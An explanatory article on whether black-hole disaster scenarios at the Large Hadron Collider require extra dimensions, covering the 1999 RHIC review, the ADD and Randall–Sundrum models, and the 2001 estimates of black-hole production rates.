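# Do Black-Hole Risk Scenarios for the Large Hadron Collider Depend on Extra Dimensions?

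## Why ordinary gravity is too weak for a collider to make black holes

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva, in a ring-shaped tunnel 27 kilometers around. Two beams of protons travel through the tunnel in opposite directions and cross at a few points, where some of the protons collide. In the years around the LHC's start-up in 2008, critics warned that a collision might create a microscopic black hole, a region where gravity is so strong that nothing can escape, and that the hole might then sink into the Earth and absorb it.

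If gravity between colliding particles follows the same law as gravity between planets, the LHC has only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the energy it would need to make a black hole. Black holes at the LHC became a serious research topic in 2001, when two pairs of physicists argued that space may have extra dimensions, beyond the familiar three, that make gravity much stronger at short distances. Making a dangerous black hole takes more than making a black hole, so whether each requires extra dimensions is a separate question.

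### Energy, mass and the size of a horizon

Particle physicists measure energy in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt; a GeV is a billion electronvolts and a TeV a trillion. Because energy and mass are related by E = mc², physicists use the same units for mass, and a proton has a mass of 0.94 GeV. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law-review article on the controversy, reports that the LHC is designed to give each proton 7 TeV, so two colliding protons have a combined energy of 14 TeV, seven times what the nearest rival machine could reach.

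In everyday terms, 14 TeV is very little energy. CERN's *The LHC demystified or how to dispel misconceptions about the accelerator* compares 1 TeV to the energy of a mosquito in flight, so a 14 TeV proton collision has the energy of about a dozen flying mosquitoes. The LHC concentrates this energy into a space far smaller than an atom. But protons are made of quarks and gluons, together called partons, and the most violent collisions take place between one parton from each proton. Each parton carries only a share of its proton's energy, so these collisions have less than 14 TeV.

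General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives the size to which one must compress a mass M to turn it into a black hole. The radius is

r = 2GM/c²

where G is Newton's constant, which sets the strength of gravity, and c is the speed of light. This is the horizon radius: nothing inside it can get out. For the Sun it is 3 kilometers, for the Earth 9 millimeters. An energy of 14 TeV corresponds to a mass of 2.5 × 10⁻²³ kilograms, and the formula then gives about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁰ meters. A proton has a radius of about 10⁻¹⁵ meters. The ratio between the two is 2.5 × 10³⁴, which is also the ratio between a distance of 2,600 light years and a proton.

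Partons have no known size, but quantum mechanics prevents them from getting close enough together to form a black hole. A particle of energy E behaves as a wave, and nothing can confine it to a region much smaller than ħc/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a parton with 7 TeV, this is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ meters, still too large by a factor of nearly 10³⁰. *Catalysis of Black Holes/Wormholes Formation in High Energy Collisions* (2009) makes the same comparison for particles of about 1 TeV. With ordinary gravity, their horizon radius is on the order of 10⁻⁵¹ meters, negligible compared with their wavelength.

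As the energy rises, the wavelength shrinks and the horizon radius grows, until the two become comparable near √(ħc⁵/G), or 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV. This is the Planck mass, called the *four-dimensional* Planck mass here, counting three dimensions of space and one of time, because extra dimensions would change the energy at which gravity becomes strong. *Mini-review on mini-black holes from the mini-Big Bang* (2014) derives the same threshold from the hoop conjecture, which Kip Thorne proposed in 1972. Under this conjecture, a black hole forms when a mass becomes so compact that a hoop the size of its horizon can pass around it in every direction. The collision energy must then exceed the Planck mass. That is about the energy in a car's full tank of gasoline, but a collider would have to give it to a single pair of particles. The LHC's 14 TeV is about a millionth of a billionth of that energy.

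The same weakness makes the expected production rate tiny. The rate depends on the cross section, the effective target area that one particle presents to another. *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC* (Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker, 2008) gives the usual estimate for black holes as πr², the area of a disk with the horizon radius. With ordinary gravity and 14 TeV, this area is 4 × 10⁻⁹⁹ square meters, or 4 × 10⁻⁷¹ barns (one barn, 10⁻²⁸ square meters, is about the area of a heavy nucleus seen face on). The rate is the cross section multiplied by the collider's luminosity, and the *Mini-review* gives the LHC's design luminosity as about 10³⁸ per square meter per second. One black hole would then appear about every 2 × 10⁶⁰ seconds, while the universe is only 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. This estimated rate is still too high, because the disk formula holds only above the energy at which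 gravity becomes strong. Koch and colleagues multiply the formula by a factor that cuts production off below that threshold.

### The 1999 review for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider

Physicists had relied on this weakness to answer a public alarm before the LHC existed. In March 1999 *Scientific American* published an article about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. A reader, Walter Wagner, wrote to ask whether it could make a miniature black hole. His letter appeared in the July issue, and the mailing-list thread *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (1999) preserves it along with the magazine's reply. Wagner imagined a hole that would fall toward the center of the planet, absorbing matter on the way, and devour the whole planet "within minutes". He calculated that RHIC did not have the energy to make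 one, but the calculations might be wrong, and he ended the letter by asking whether the collider was "for certain below the threshold".

Frank Wilczek, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, answered for the magazine. He wrote that the energy densities and volumes at RHIC were "nowhere near large enough to produce strong gravitational fields". He added that the machine might conceivably produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of a new form of quark matter, but that a disaster from those was not plausible either. Newspapers took up the story, and on July 18 the London *Sunday Times* ran it under a headline about a machine that could destroy the Earth. In *The Safety of Strangelets*, *Scientific American*'s later account, Wong presents the review that followed as Brookhaven's response to this coverage. But John Marburger, the laboratory's director, told *Newsday* that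 the decision to ask for a review was already several weeks old.

Marburger gave the task to the physicists Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek. Most of Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concerns strangelets, and about a page covers gravity. The review first argues that total energy does not determine the danger, because if it did, hitting a fastball would be more dangerous than any accelerator experiment. It then estimates the strength of gravity in two ways.

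The classical estimate is 2GM/(Rc²), the horizon radius of a mass M divided by the size R of the region containing it. When this ratio reaches 1, a horizon appears and the mass is a black hole. To get an upper bound, Busza and colleagues put all the collision energy, which they took as 10⁴ GeV, into the smallest region they could justify, 10⁻¹⁵ meters reduced a hundredfold because relativity flattens fast-moving nuclei along their direction of travel. They also ignored the particles' electric charge and momentum, both of which resist collapse, and still got a ratio of only 10⁻²².

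That number does not follow from their inputs. A mass of 10⁴ GeV has a horizon radius of about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰ meters, and dividing by 10⁻¹⁷ meters gives 3 × 10⁻³³. The error appears in both the original report and the revised paper. It makes gravity look eleven orders of magnitude too strong, so correcting it strengthens their case.

The quantum estimate concerns the probability that a collision emits a graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. It depends on GE²/(ħc⁵), the square of the ratio of the collision energy to the four-dimensional Planck mass. The review uses 200 GeV, the energy of one pair of colliding nucleons (protons or neutrons) rather than of whole nuclei, and obtains about 10⁻³⁴. Jaffe gave the press the same comparison without squaring the ratio, saying that RHIC's energies were about 17 orders of magnitude below those at which quantum gravity matters. Busza and colleagues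 granted that stronger accelerators would get higher values, but wrote that for the foreseeable future "values even remotely approaching unity are a pipe dream". Entering the LHC's 14 TeV into their formula raises the result to 10⁻³⁰, which is still far below unity.

Both formulas use the everyday value of Newton's G, which the review applies at 10⁻¹⁷ meters and below without comment. Yet as late as 2008, Koch and colleagues reported that experiments had confirmed the ordinary behavior of gravity only down to about a micrometer (10⁻⁶ meters), eleven orders of magnitude larger than the collision. The extrapolation was natural, and a modest error in it would not matter. The conclusion would stand even if gravity at collider distances were a million times stronger than Newton's law predicts. Only a change of roughly thirty orders of magnitude would overturn it, and theorists had proposed a change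 of that size a year before the review.

The review also gave a second argument for RHIC's safety, one that did not involve G. The Tevatron near Chicago and the LEP collider at CERN had already collided elementary particles at higher energies than RHIC's partons would have, without any sign of gravitational clumping. This was good evidence about RHIC, but it could not carry over to the LHC, which was built to exceed those machines' energies. For the LHC, the 1999 gravity argument therefore depends on the assumption about short distances. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* accordingly says that making microscopic black holes there is impossible *according to* the well-established properties of gravity that Einstein's relativity describes.

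### Five conditions for a disaster

Even if the assumption fails, several other things would have to go wrong to cause a disaster. Koch and colleagues arrange them as a tree of assumptions that begins with strong gravity and branches according to how the black hole behaves. In *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) separately examine whether a hole would survive, whether the Earth would trap it, and how quickly it would grow. Together, these analyses give five conditions that must all hold for a disaster to occur.

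1. **Gravity becomes strong near a TeV.** The energy at which gravity really becomes strong must lie some sixteen orders of magnitude below the four-dimensional Planck mass, within the LHC's reach. Koch and colleagues state this condition as the existence of extra dimensions. Strictly, it concerns only the strength of gravity at very short distances, whatever the cause.

2. **Collisions form a black hole.** In the simple picture that *How to Create Black Holes on Earth?* draws, two partons pass each other at a distance smaller than the horizon radius for their combined energy. A horizon must then actually close around them. Koch and colleagues list this as a separate assumption, because quantum effects of gravity could interfere with what general relativity predicts.

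3. **The hole does not evaporate.** In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes emit particles as a hot body does, and lose mass in the process. This Hawking radiation is more intense the smaller the hole, so a microscopic one should disappear almost at once, on a natural time scale that Giddings and Mangano put at around 10⁻²⁷ seconds. For a disaster the radiation must be absent, or so weak that the hole takes in more than it gives off.

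4. **The hole stays in the Earth.** An object that moves faster than about 11 kilometers per second escapes the Earth's gravity unless something slows it down. What happens depends on the hole's speed when it forms and on its electric charge, since a charged particle loses energy to the atoms it passes and a neutral one hardly notices them.

5. **The hole grows fast enough to matter.** It begins far smaller than an atomic nucleus and has to gather matter from its surroundings. Giddings and Mangano compare the time this takes with the natural lifetime of the Sun, which will put an end to the Earth in any case.

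The first two conditions determine whether the LHC can make a black hole, and the hole is dangerous only if the other three also hold. Extra dimensions matter for the first condition, because they could make gravity strong at a TeV, and for the fifth. A trapped hole grows by pulling in matter from distances much larger than its horizon, and its pull depends on the law that gravity follows at those distances. In models with extra dimensions, gravity follows a steeper law out to a certain distance, the crossover radius, and Newton's law beyond it. How long the hole takes to grow therefore depends on how large the extra dimensions are. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), a report for CERN, points out that if they are very small, the growth driven by the stronger gravity ends while the hole is still microscopic.

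## How extra dimensions could make gravity strong at collider energies

In 1998, a year before the Brookhaven review, three theorists proposed that gravity may be far stronger at distances below about a millimeter than Newton's law predicts. They wanted to explain why gravity is so weak compared with the other forces, a puzzle that particle physicists call the hierarchy problem, and were not addressing collider safety.

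### The hierarchy problem

A person who lifts an arm overcomes the gravitational pull of the Earth with the electrical forces in a few muscles. Dimopoulos (2026) uses this example in *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980–2000* to show how weak gravity is, then restates the problem in terms of energy. The weak scale, the energy associated with the weak nuclear force and the masses of the particles that carry it, lies between about 100 GeV and 1 TeV. The four-dimensional Planck mass is about seventeen orders of magnitude higher, and no established theory explains the gap.

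Quantum mechanics makes the gap harder to accept. Every heavier particle that interacts with the Higgs boson affects its mass, which is tied to the weak scale. If there are particles with masses near the Planck mass, their effects must cancel to about one part in 10³⁴, or the Higgs would be far heavier than it is. The best-known remedy, supersymmetry, gives every known particle a partner whose effects cancel the large contributions to the Higgs mass, but it still assumes that the Planck mass is high.

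Arkani-Hamed, Dimopoulos and Dvali (1998), in *The Hierarchy Problem and New Dimensions at a Millimeter*, questioned the Planck mass. Experiments had probed the other forces down to distances corresponding to the weak scale, but had accurately measured gravity only at around a centimeter. Dimopoulos recalls learning from a Stanford colleague, Peter Michelson, how little was known about gravity below two centimeters. The Planck mass of 10¹⁹ GeV assumes that Newton's law holds from about a centimeter down to 10⁻³⁵ meters, across 33 orders of magnitude. If gravity becomes strong near a TeV instead, nature has only one basic energy scale in this range, and the gap between the weak and Planck scales disappears.

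### Large flat dimensions

Theodor Kaluza and Oskar Klein worked with extra dimensions in the 1920s, and string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, requires them. An extra dimension can go unnoticed if it is compact, meaning it closes on itself like the circumference of a drinking straw. From far away, the straw looks like a line because its circumference is too small to see. Theorists had usually assumed that the extra dimensions were close to the Planck length. In the ADD model, named after its three authors, they are much larger.

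Gauss's law shows that extra dimensions make gravity weaken faster with distance. We can picture the pull of a mass as a fixed number of field lines spreading out from it, where the force at any point is proportional to the density of the lines. In three dimensions, the lines cross a sphere whose area grows as r², so the force falls as 1/r². With n extra dimensions, the surface around the mass grows as r²⁺ⁿ, so the force falls as 1/r²⁺ⁿ. If n is 2, doubling the distance cuts the force to a sixteenth instead of a quarter.

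This steeper law holds only at distances much smaller than the radius R of the extra dimensions. Farther out, the lines have already filled the extra dimensions and can go on spreading only through the three familiar ones. The force then falls as 1/r² again, but it is much weaker than it would have been, because the lines have thinned out across the extra volume. In units where ħ and c equal 1, and leaving out numerical factors, the force between masses m₁ and m₂ is

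F ≈ m₁m₂ / (M_D²⁺ⁿ r²⁺ⁿ) when r is much smaller than R,

F ≈ m₁m₂ / (M_D²⁺ⁿ Rⁿ r²) when r is much larger than R.

M_D is the fundamental Planck scale, the energy at which gravity really becomes strong. In the same units Newton's law is F = m₁m₂/(M₄² r²), where M₄ is the four-dimensional Planck mass. The two long-distance formulas must agree, so

M₄² ≈ M_D²⁺ⁿ Rⁿ.

M₄ is therefore large because the extra dimensions are large, and it no longer marks the energy at which gravity becomes strong.

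The numerical factors depend on how one defines M_D. Giudice, Rattazzi and Wells (1998), in *Quantum Gravity and Extra Dimensions at High-Energy Colliders*, take n dimensions of equal radius R, with a total volume of (2πR)ⁿ, and absorb the factors of 2π into M_D. Their exact relation is M₄² = 8π M_D²⁺ⁿ Rⁿ, and most collider work follows it. Keeping the full volume in the formula instead gives a fundamental scale that is lower by a factor of 2.5 for n = 2 and 4 for n = 6 for the same physics, so experimental limits on the scale are hard to interpret unless the convention is stated.

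Setting M_D to 1 TeV fixes the radius for each n. Giddings and Mangano give the values for two to seven extra dimensions, and the first row comes from the same formula.

| Extra dimensions (n) | Total dimensions (D) | Radius R for M_D = 1 TeV | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.2 × 10¹² m | 8 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun |
| 2 | 6 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ m | a grain of sand |
| 3 | 7 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ m | a few dozen atoms |
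| 4 | 8 | 9.7 × 10⁻¹² m | a tenth of an atom |
| 5 | 9 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ m | between an atom and a nucleus |
| 6 | 10 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ m | a few times a heavy nucleus |
| 7 | 11 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ m | a medium-sized nucleus |

A single flat extra dimension is ruled out because gravity would depart from Newton's law across the solar system, and the planets would move differently. With two or more, the departure begins at distances that nobody had tested in 1998. Later experiments have ruled out two dimensions of half a millimeter. A higher M_D makes the dimensions smaller. At an M_D of 10 TeV, two dimensions shrink a hundredfold, to about 5 micrometers, and six shrink to about 10⁻¹⁵ meters.

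The short-distance and long-distance forces are equal at the crossover radius, which Giddings and Mangano put at five to six times R. Inside this radius, gravity strengthens much faster with decreasing distance than Newton's law predicts. At 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ meters, the distance that corresponds to 1 TeV, it is stronger than the Newtonian value by a factor of about (M_D R)ⁿ. For M_D = 1 TeV, this factor is 6 × 10³⁰ regardless of the number of dimensions, because the relation between M₄ and M_D fixes it. Overturning the Brookhaven estimate would require a change of roughly this size.

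### Why ordinary matter stays on a brane

The argument works only if the other forces do not spread into the extra dimensions. If electric field lines did, the electric force would also follow a steeper law at distances below R, and atoms could not have the structure they do. Experiments had confirmed the ordinary behavior of the electric and nuclear forces down to weak-scale distances, far smaller than any radius in the table. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues therefore confined matter, light and the nuclear forces to a brane, a three-dimensional surface at most about 10⁻¹⁹ meters thick within the larger space. Only gravity travels through the rest of the space, which physicists call the bulk.

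To show that a mechanism could confine particles to the brane, Arkani-Hamed and colleagues built a model with two extra dimensions in which particles are trapped in the core of a vortex, a thin defect in a field that fills the bulk. Giudice and colleagues describe a simpler picture from string theory, in which the particles of matter and light are open strings whose ends are attached to the brane, while gravitons are closed loops, which have no ends and can leave. The confinement need not be perfect. In the original model, a collision well above a TeV could knock a particle off the brane, and the particle would carry energy away, although electric charge could not disappear with it.

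### One small warped dimension

In 1999 Randall and Sundrum, in *A Large Mass Hierarchy from a Small Extra Dimension*, obtained strong gravity near a TeV from a single extra dimension that may be very short. Their RS model has two branes, one at each end of the dimension, and ordinary matter lives on the second. The bulk between them has a negative energy density, which curves it. When Randall and Sundrum solved Einstein's equations for this arrangement, they found that the scale of ordinary distances and times changes along the extra dimension by the warp factor

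e^(−ky),

where y is the distance from the first brane and k measures the curvature.

The warp factor acts on energies much as gravity acts on light that climbs away from a star and loses energy on the way. A particle on the second brane with a fundamental mass m₀ appears to have the mass

m = m₀ e^(−kL),

where L is the length of the dimension. To bring a mass near 10¹⁹ GeV down to about a TeV, the exponential must supply a factor of 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶, and for this kL need only be between 35 and 37. A flat dimension has to be astronomically long because M₄² grows only in proportion to its length, whereas the effect of a warped one grows exponentially. If k is near the Planck scale, L comes to about 10⁻³³ meters.

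Randall and Sundrum write the length of the extra dimension as πr_c and say that kr_c must be about 50. That is a slip, since 50 would produce a factor of 10⁶⁸. Their target of 10¹⁵ requires a kr_c of 11, and *Anomaly Puzzle, Curved-Spacetime Spinor Hamiltonian, and String Phenomenology* (2011) uses about 12.

One can also describe the model from the second brane, taking the TeV as the fundamental scale. Ordinary gravity is then weak because the graviton's wave is concentrated near the first brane and barely overlaps with matter on the second. But the RS model, like the ADD model, also has heavier gravitons. An observer on the brane cannot see a graviton's motion through a compact dimension and measures the energy of that motion as mass. Quantum mechanics allows only certain energies for this motion, so these heavier particles, called Kaluza–Klein gravitons, have a series of distinct masses.

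In the ADD model with two half-millimeter extra dimensions, the graviton masses are spaced less than a thousandth of an electronvolt apart. Each graviton interacts as weakly as an ordinary one, and the combined effect is noticeable only because a collision can produce any of an immense number of them. In the RS model, the spacing is about a TeV, and each heavy graviton interacts some 10¹⁵ times more strongly than an ordinary one. Gravity therefore becomes strong at collider energies, while stars and tabletop experiments have too little energy to produce the heavy gravitons.

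Unlike the brane in the ADD model, the second brane here serves to fix the masses of the particles on it, and only the Higgs needs to be at or near it for this to work. Randall and Sundrum put all ordinary matter there, but theorists soon realized that the other known particles can spread through a warped dimension, as Demiragli and Pomarol (2023) explain in *Extra Dimensions*, a review for the Particle Data Group. They also describe a mathematical correspondence between warped models and theories of strongly interacting particles in ordinary four-dimensional spacetime. In such cases, an extra dimension may be one of two ways to describe the same physics.

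Size and warping can work together. Giddings and Mangano combine them in the approximate relation

M₄²/M_D² ≈ (M_D R)ⁿ e^(2ΔA),

where M₄ is here the Planck mass divided by √(8π) and e^(ΔA) is the ratio between the largest warp factor in the bulk and the one where ordinary matter sits. Without warping, this reproduces the table. If the ratio is 1,000 and there are six extra dimensions, the radius for M_D = 1 TeV drops tenfold, from 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ meters. For one dimension with a ratio of about 2 × 10¹⁵, it drops from the scale of the solar system to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ meters, measured in units natural to our brane.

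M_D therefore does not determine how far the stronger gravity reaches. In a strongly warped model, the extra force weakens exponentially with distance. With one warped extra dimension, gravity would return to Newton's law within a few times 10⁻¹⁸ meters, according to Giddings and Mangano's formula. In a flat model with two extra dimensions and the same M_D, the crossover is at more than two millimeters. A collider might make black holes equally well in both models, but the forces governing a trapped hole's growth would be very different.

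### Objections to the models

Randall and Sundrum looked for an alternative to large flat dimensions because the ADD model replaces one gap with another. It removes the gap between the weak scale and the Planck mass but introduces one between the size of the extra dimensions and the much smaller length that corresponds to a TeV. Giudice and colleagues made the same point in 1998, writing that the solution was incomplete until someone could predict R, the radius of the extra dimensions. Adding dimensions narrows the new gap but does not close it. For M_D = 1 TeV, the radius exceeds the fundamental length by a factor of 2 × 10¹⁵ with two extra dimensions and by about 10⁵ with six.

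Arkani-Hamed, Dimopoulos and March-Russell (1998), who defend the model, conceded this when they subtitled *Stabilization of Sub-Millimeter Dimensions* "The New Guise of the Hierarchy Problem". They looked for mechanisms that would keep the dimensions from either expanding or collapsing to the fundamental length. A small positive energy density in the bulk can prevent expansion. To prevent collapse, they proposed either a crystal-like lattice of many branes that hold one another apart or a large conserved charge. They compared this charge to the number of protons and neutrons in a human body, which makes the body large compared with an atom.

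These mechanisms hold the dimensions at a large size, but physicists have to assume the large number or the small energy density rather than derive it. The paper's proposal could keep these values stable, because quantum corrections cannot shift a conserved whole number, and supersymmetry in the bulk could protect the energy density. The Higgs mass in the usual picture has no such protection. Nearly three decades later, Dimopoulos still describes the origin of the large size as unexplained.

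The RS model has no large number to explain, but it needs other adjustments. The energy densities of the two branes must be equal and opposite, and must match that of the bulk exactly. Something must also fix the length of the dimension, because a small change in kL has a large effect on masses. Randall and Sundrum called this an essential part of the theory that their paper did not work out.

Proton decay is a problem for both models. Experiments show that a proton lives for more than 10³⁴ years on average. Theories that extend the Standard Model generally allow it to decay through the brief appearance of very heavy particles, at a rate proportional to 1/M⁴, where M is the energy scale of the new physics. A scale near 10¹⁶ GeV makes the decay slow enough to have escaped detection. If M is 1 TeV and nothing else suppresses the decay, the proton should last about a trillionth of a second.

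Some new symmetry, or another mechanism, must therefore forbid the decay. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues replied that any new theory at the weak scale needs one, and that an unknown theory of quantum gravity governed the physics above a TeV in their model. They assumed that this theory did not cause the decay. Randall and Sundrum listed proton decay among the remaining challenges. The reply is fair, since supersymmetric theories face a version of the same difficulty, but it doesn't explain why the decay would not happen in these models.

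Both objections weaken the case for expecting these extra dimensions. They matter less to what would follow if the dimensions exist, because the force law and the value of M_D do not depend on why R is large. The motive for proposing the dimensions has also lost some of its appeal. Dimopoulos writes that the simplest solutions to the hierarchy problem at the weak scale remain unconfirmed and severely constrained after the LHC's results, and he now favors a different approach. Work on large dimensions continues, however. Anchordoqui, Antoniadis and Lüst suggest in *Two Micron-Size Dark Dimensions* (2025) that two dimensions of about a micrometer might address the hierarchy problem. With a radius of exactly one micrometer, M_D would be about 22 TeV, more than the energy of an LHC collision.

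### Black holes in the models before 2001

Theorists began to work out what the ADD model implies for black holes within months. Argyres, Dimopoulos and March-Russell (1998), in *Black Holes and Sub-millimeter Dimensions*, considered holes smaller than the extra dimensions, which are surrounded by the steeper force law on all sides. They estimated the horizon radius by an old method of Laplace's, asking at what distance a particle moving at the speed of light could just escape. In ordinary gravity this radius is proportional to the mass M. With n extra dimensions it becomes

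r ≈ (1/M_D) (M/M_D)^(1/(n+1)),

leaving out numerical factors. For a mass of a few TeV and M_D = 1 TeV, r is on the order of 10⁻¹⁹ meters, while the ordinary formula gives about 10⁻⁵⁰.

A black hole of a given mass is therefore much larger than in ordinary gravity, and matter needs less compression to form one. It is also colder, and it lasts longer because it radiates more slowly. These differences persist until the hole outgrows the extra dimensions, which for n = 2 happens at about a hundredth of the Earth's mass. Argyres and colleagues also noted that the mass of the lightest black hole that can be described without a full theory of quantum gravity drops from about 10¹⁹ GeV to about 1 TeV. They were interested in cosmology, however, and applied the results to black holes that might have formed in the early universe and might make up dark matter.

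In *A Model for High Energy Scattering in Quantum Gravity*, Banks and Fischler (1999) proposed that when two particles collide at energies well above M_D and pass within the horizon radius for their combined energy, they almost always form a single black hole, which then decays by Hawking radiation. Since the horizon radius grows with energy, black hole formation should increasingly replace other violent processes as the energy rises, and fewer particles should come out at large angles to the beams. Banks and Fischler guessed that their description would hold above about ten times M_D. They doubted that these effects would appear at the accelerators then planned, which included the LHC, but wrote that if the LHC found other evidence of large extra dimensions, physicists would have a strong reason to build a larger machine.

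Part of their pessimism came from a belief, shared with Argyres and colleagues, that the holes would decay almost invisibly. A small black hole is hot enough to emit a vast number of different Kaluza–Klein gravitons, which would escape into the bulk. Argyres and colleagues argued that particles on the brane have so little room by comparison that a hole would release at most about 1 TeV of visible energy over its lifetime.

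Emparan, Horowitz and Myers (2000), in *Black Holes Radiate Mainly on the Brane*, showed that most of a black hole's radiation should stay on the brane rather than escape into the bulk. A hot object radiates at a rate proportional to its surface area times its temperature raised to the number of spacetime dimensions. A black hole of radius r has a temperature of about 1/r. In six dimensions, its area is proportional to r⁴, so the rate is proportional to r⁴/r⁶. On the brane, which has four dimensions, the rate is proportional to r²/r⁴. Both simplify to 1/r², so a type of particle that lives on the brane carries away about as much energy as one that moves through the bulk. Since the brane has dozens of types and the bulk may have only the graviton, most of the radiation should be visible.

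In earlier papers, Argyres and colleagues had mistakenly treated particles on the brane as bulk particles squeezed into a small space, when they are four-dimensional from the start. Banks and Fischler had counted the Kaluza–Klein gravitons correctly but overlooked that each one is spread across the whole bulk and hardly overlaps with a tiny hole. This small overlap cancels the advantage of their number. Emparan and colleagues put in the numerical factors and found that a hole radiates 3.7 times as much into a single type of brane particle as into a single bulk type in six dimensions, and 1.5 times as much in ten. They left the effects of the particles' spin to later work. In *Validity of Emparan-Horowitz-Myers argument in Hawking radiation into massless spin-2 fields*, Jung and Park later examined gravitons in more detail and concluded that experiments could not ignore the energy that gravitons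 carry into the bulk.

The result made black holes a more promising target for experiments, because detectors could record their decay. But Emparan and colleagues expected holes large enough for Hawking's theory to apply to appear only at energies of around 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's design energy. They calculated that, with two extra dimensions, a hole of that mass would last about 10⁻²⁵ seconds.

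## The 2001 proposal that the LHC could produce black holes

Before 2001, theorists expected that the LHC would have too little energy to make black holes, even with extra dimensions. In June 2001, two pairs of physicists independently accepted a lower energy threshold and calculated how many black holes the LHC would make. Giddings and Thomas, in *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories*, calculated a rate of about one per second if gravity becomes strong at 1 TeV. Days later, Dimopoulos and Landsberg gave the same rate in *Black Holes at the LHC* and proposed a way to measure the number of extra dimensions.

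Both papers assume the first of the five conditions for a disaster, that gravity becomes strong near a TeV. They argue for the second and predict that the third would not be met, because the black holes would evaporate.

### Why the cross section is about πr²

Both papers assume that two partons form a black hole if their impact parameter, the distance by which their paths would miss if neither affected the other, is less than the horizon radius r for their combined energy E. Seen along the beam, the second parton has to hit a disk of radius r around the first, so the cross section is about

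σ ≈ πr².

Giddings and Thomas argued that the details of the collision hardly matter. In general relativity, the gravitational field of a very fast particle flattens into a thin shock wave that travels with it. When two such waves meet, a horizon should form before the partons come into contact. The rest of the collision, no matter how violent, then happens inside the horizon and cannot undo it. Giddings and Thomas multiplied πr² by an unknown factor of order one to allow for energy that escapes and for the exact impact parameter at which holes stop forming. They set this factor to 1 for their estimates.

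In *Black hole production in TeV-scale gravity, and the future of high energy physics*, Giddings based the same formula on the hoop conjecture and on earlier calculations for head-on collisions in four dimensions. Other physicists soon disputed it, and Eardley and Giddings began to test it for off-center collisions in *Classical Black Hole Production in High-Energy Collisions* (2002). Physicists still use the disk formula, with corrections. In *Constraining ADD black holes at the LHC with √s = 14 TeV*, Ahmad, Gupta and Ali (2026) replace r with a calculated maximum impact parameter and allow for energy lost while the hole forms.

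The formula contains no small coupling factor. When two quarks scatter through the electromagnetic force, the cross section includes the square of a constant equal to about 1/137, because a charged particle has only a small chance of emitting or absorbing a photon. Making a new particle usually takes several such steps, each of which reduces the rate. To make a black hole, any two quarks or gluons only have to pass close enough to each other, whereas most new particles can come only from certain combinations. At an energy equal to a fundamental scale of 1 TeV, the cross section for making a black hole is about 1/TeV², or 400 picobarns (a picobarn is 10⁻¹² barns).

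The cross section also grows with energy. Since r is proportional to E^(1/(n+1)), the area is proportional to E^(2/(n+1)). Doubling the energy increases the area by 59 percent with two extra dimensions and by 22 percent with six. The cross sections of other violent processes between partons typically fall as 1/E², so doubling the energy reduces them to a quarter.

This growth explains Giddings and Thomas's subtitle, "The End of Short Distance Physics". Physicists study smaller distances by raising the collision energy. Once the energy is high enough to make black holes, raising it further only makes bigger ones, and their horizons hide whatever happens at shorter distances. But Giddings and Thomas argued that experiments could still use black holes to map the extra dimensions. A large enough hole would reach the edge of an extra dimension, or a region where the dimension curves, and the cross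 section would then grow at a different rate.

### From partons to the LHC's rate

The LHC collides protons, so the parton cross section has to be weighted by how often partons carry enough energy. Experiments have measured the parton distribution functions f(x), which give the number of partons of each type that carry a fraction x of a proton's momentum. For a minimum hole mass M_min and a proton collision energy of √s, the total cross section is

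σ(pp → hole) = Σ ∫∫ f_i(x₁) f_j(x₂) σ(E) dx₁ dx₂, with E² = x₁x₂s.

The sum covers all pairs of parton types, and the integral covers all momentum fractions for which E is at least M_min. If two partons carry equal fractions of their protons' momentum, each needs 36 percent to make a 5 TeV black hole in a 14 TeV collision, and 71 percent to make a 10 TeV one. Partons carrying 71 percent are extremely rare, so the LHC would make far fewer heavy black holes than light ones, even though the parton cross section grows with energy.

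Giddings and Thomas calculated the following cross sections, in femtobarns (fb, 10⁻¹⁵ barns), for a Planck scale of 1 TeV. They assumed that the LHC would deliver 30 inverse femtobarns of collisions a year, enough for a process with a cross section of 1 fb to happen 30 times. The last column multiplies each cross section by 30 to give the expected number of events per year.

| Minimum mass | n = 4 (D = 8) | n = 6 (D = 10) | Holes per year, n = 6 |
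|---|---|---|---|
| 5 TeV | 1.6 × 10⁵ fb | 2.4 × 10⁵ fb | 7 million |
| 7 TeV | 6.1 × 10³ fb | 8.9 × 10³ fb | 270,000 |
| 10 TeV | 6.9 fb | 10 fb | 300 |

A collider takes data for roughly ten million seconds a year, so seven million holes a year is nearly one per second of running, and 300 a year is about three per day of running. At the higher rate, the LHC would make black holes only a few times less often than it makes pairs of top quarks, the heaviest known particles. Doubling the minimum mass cuts the rate by a factor of 24,000, while the number of extra dimensions has little effect on it.

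Dimopoulos and Landsberg estimated that the LHC would produce more than 10⁷ black holes a year if the Planck scale were 1 TeV. They compared this with the number of Z bosons, carriers of the weak force, that the LEP collider had made in its lifetime. Their cross sections range from 0.5 nanobarns (500,000 femtobarns) for a Planck scale of 2 TeV and seven extra dimensions to 120 femtobarns for 6 TeV and three extra dimensions. Even at 120 femtobarns, the LHC would produce 3,600 black holes a year.

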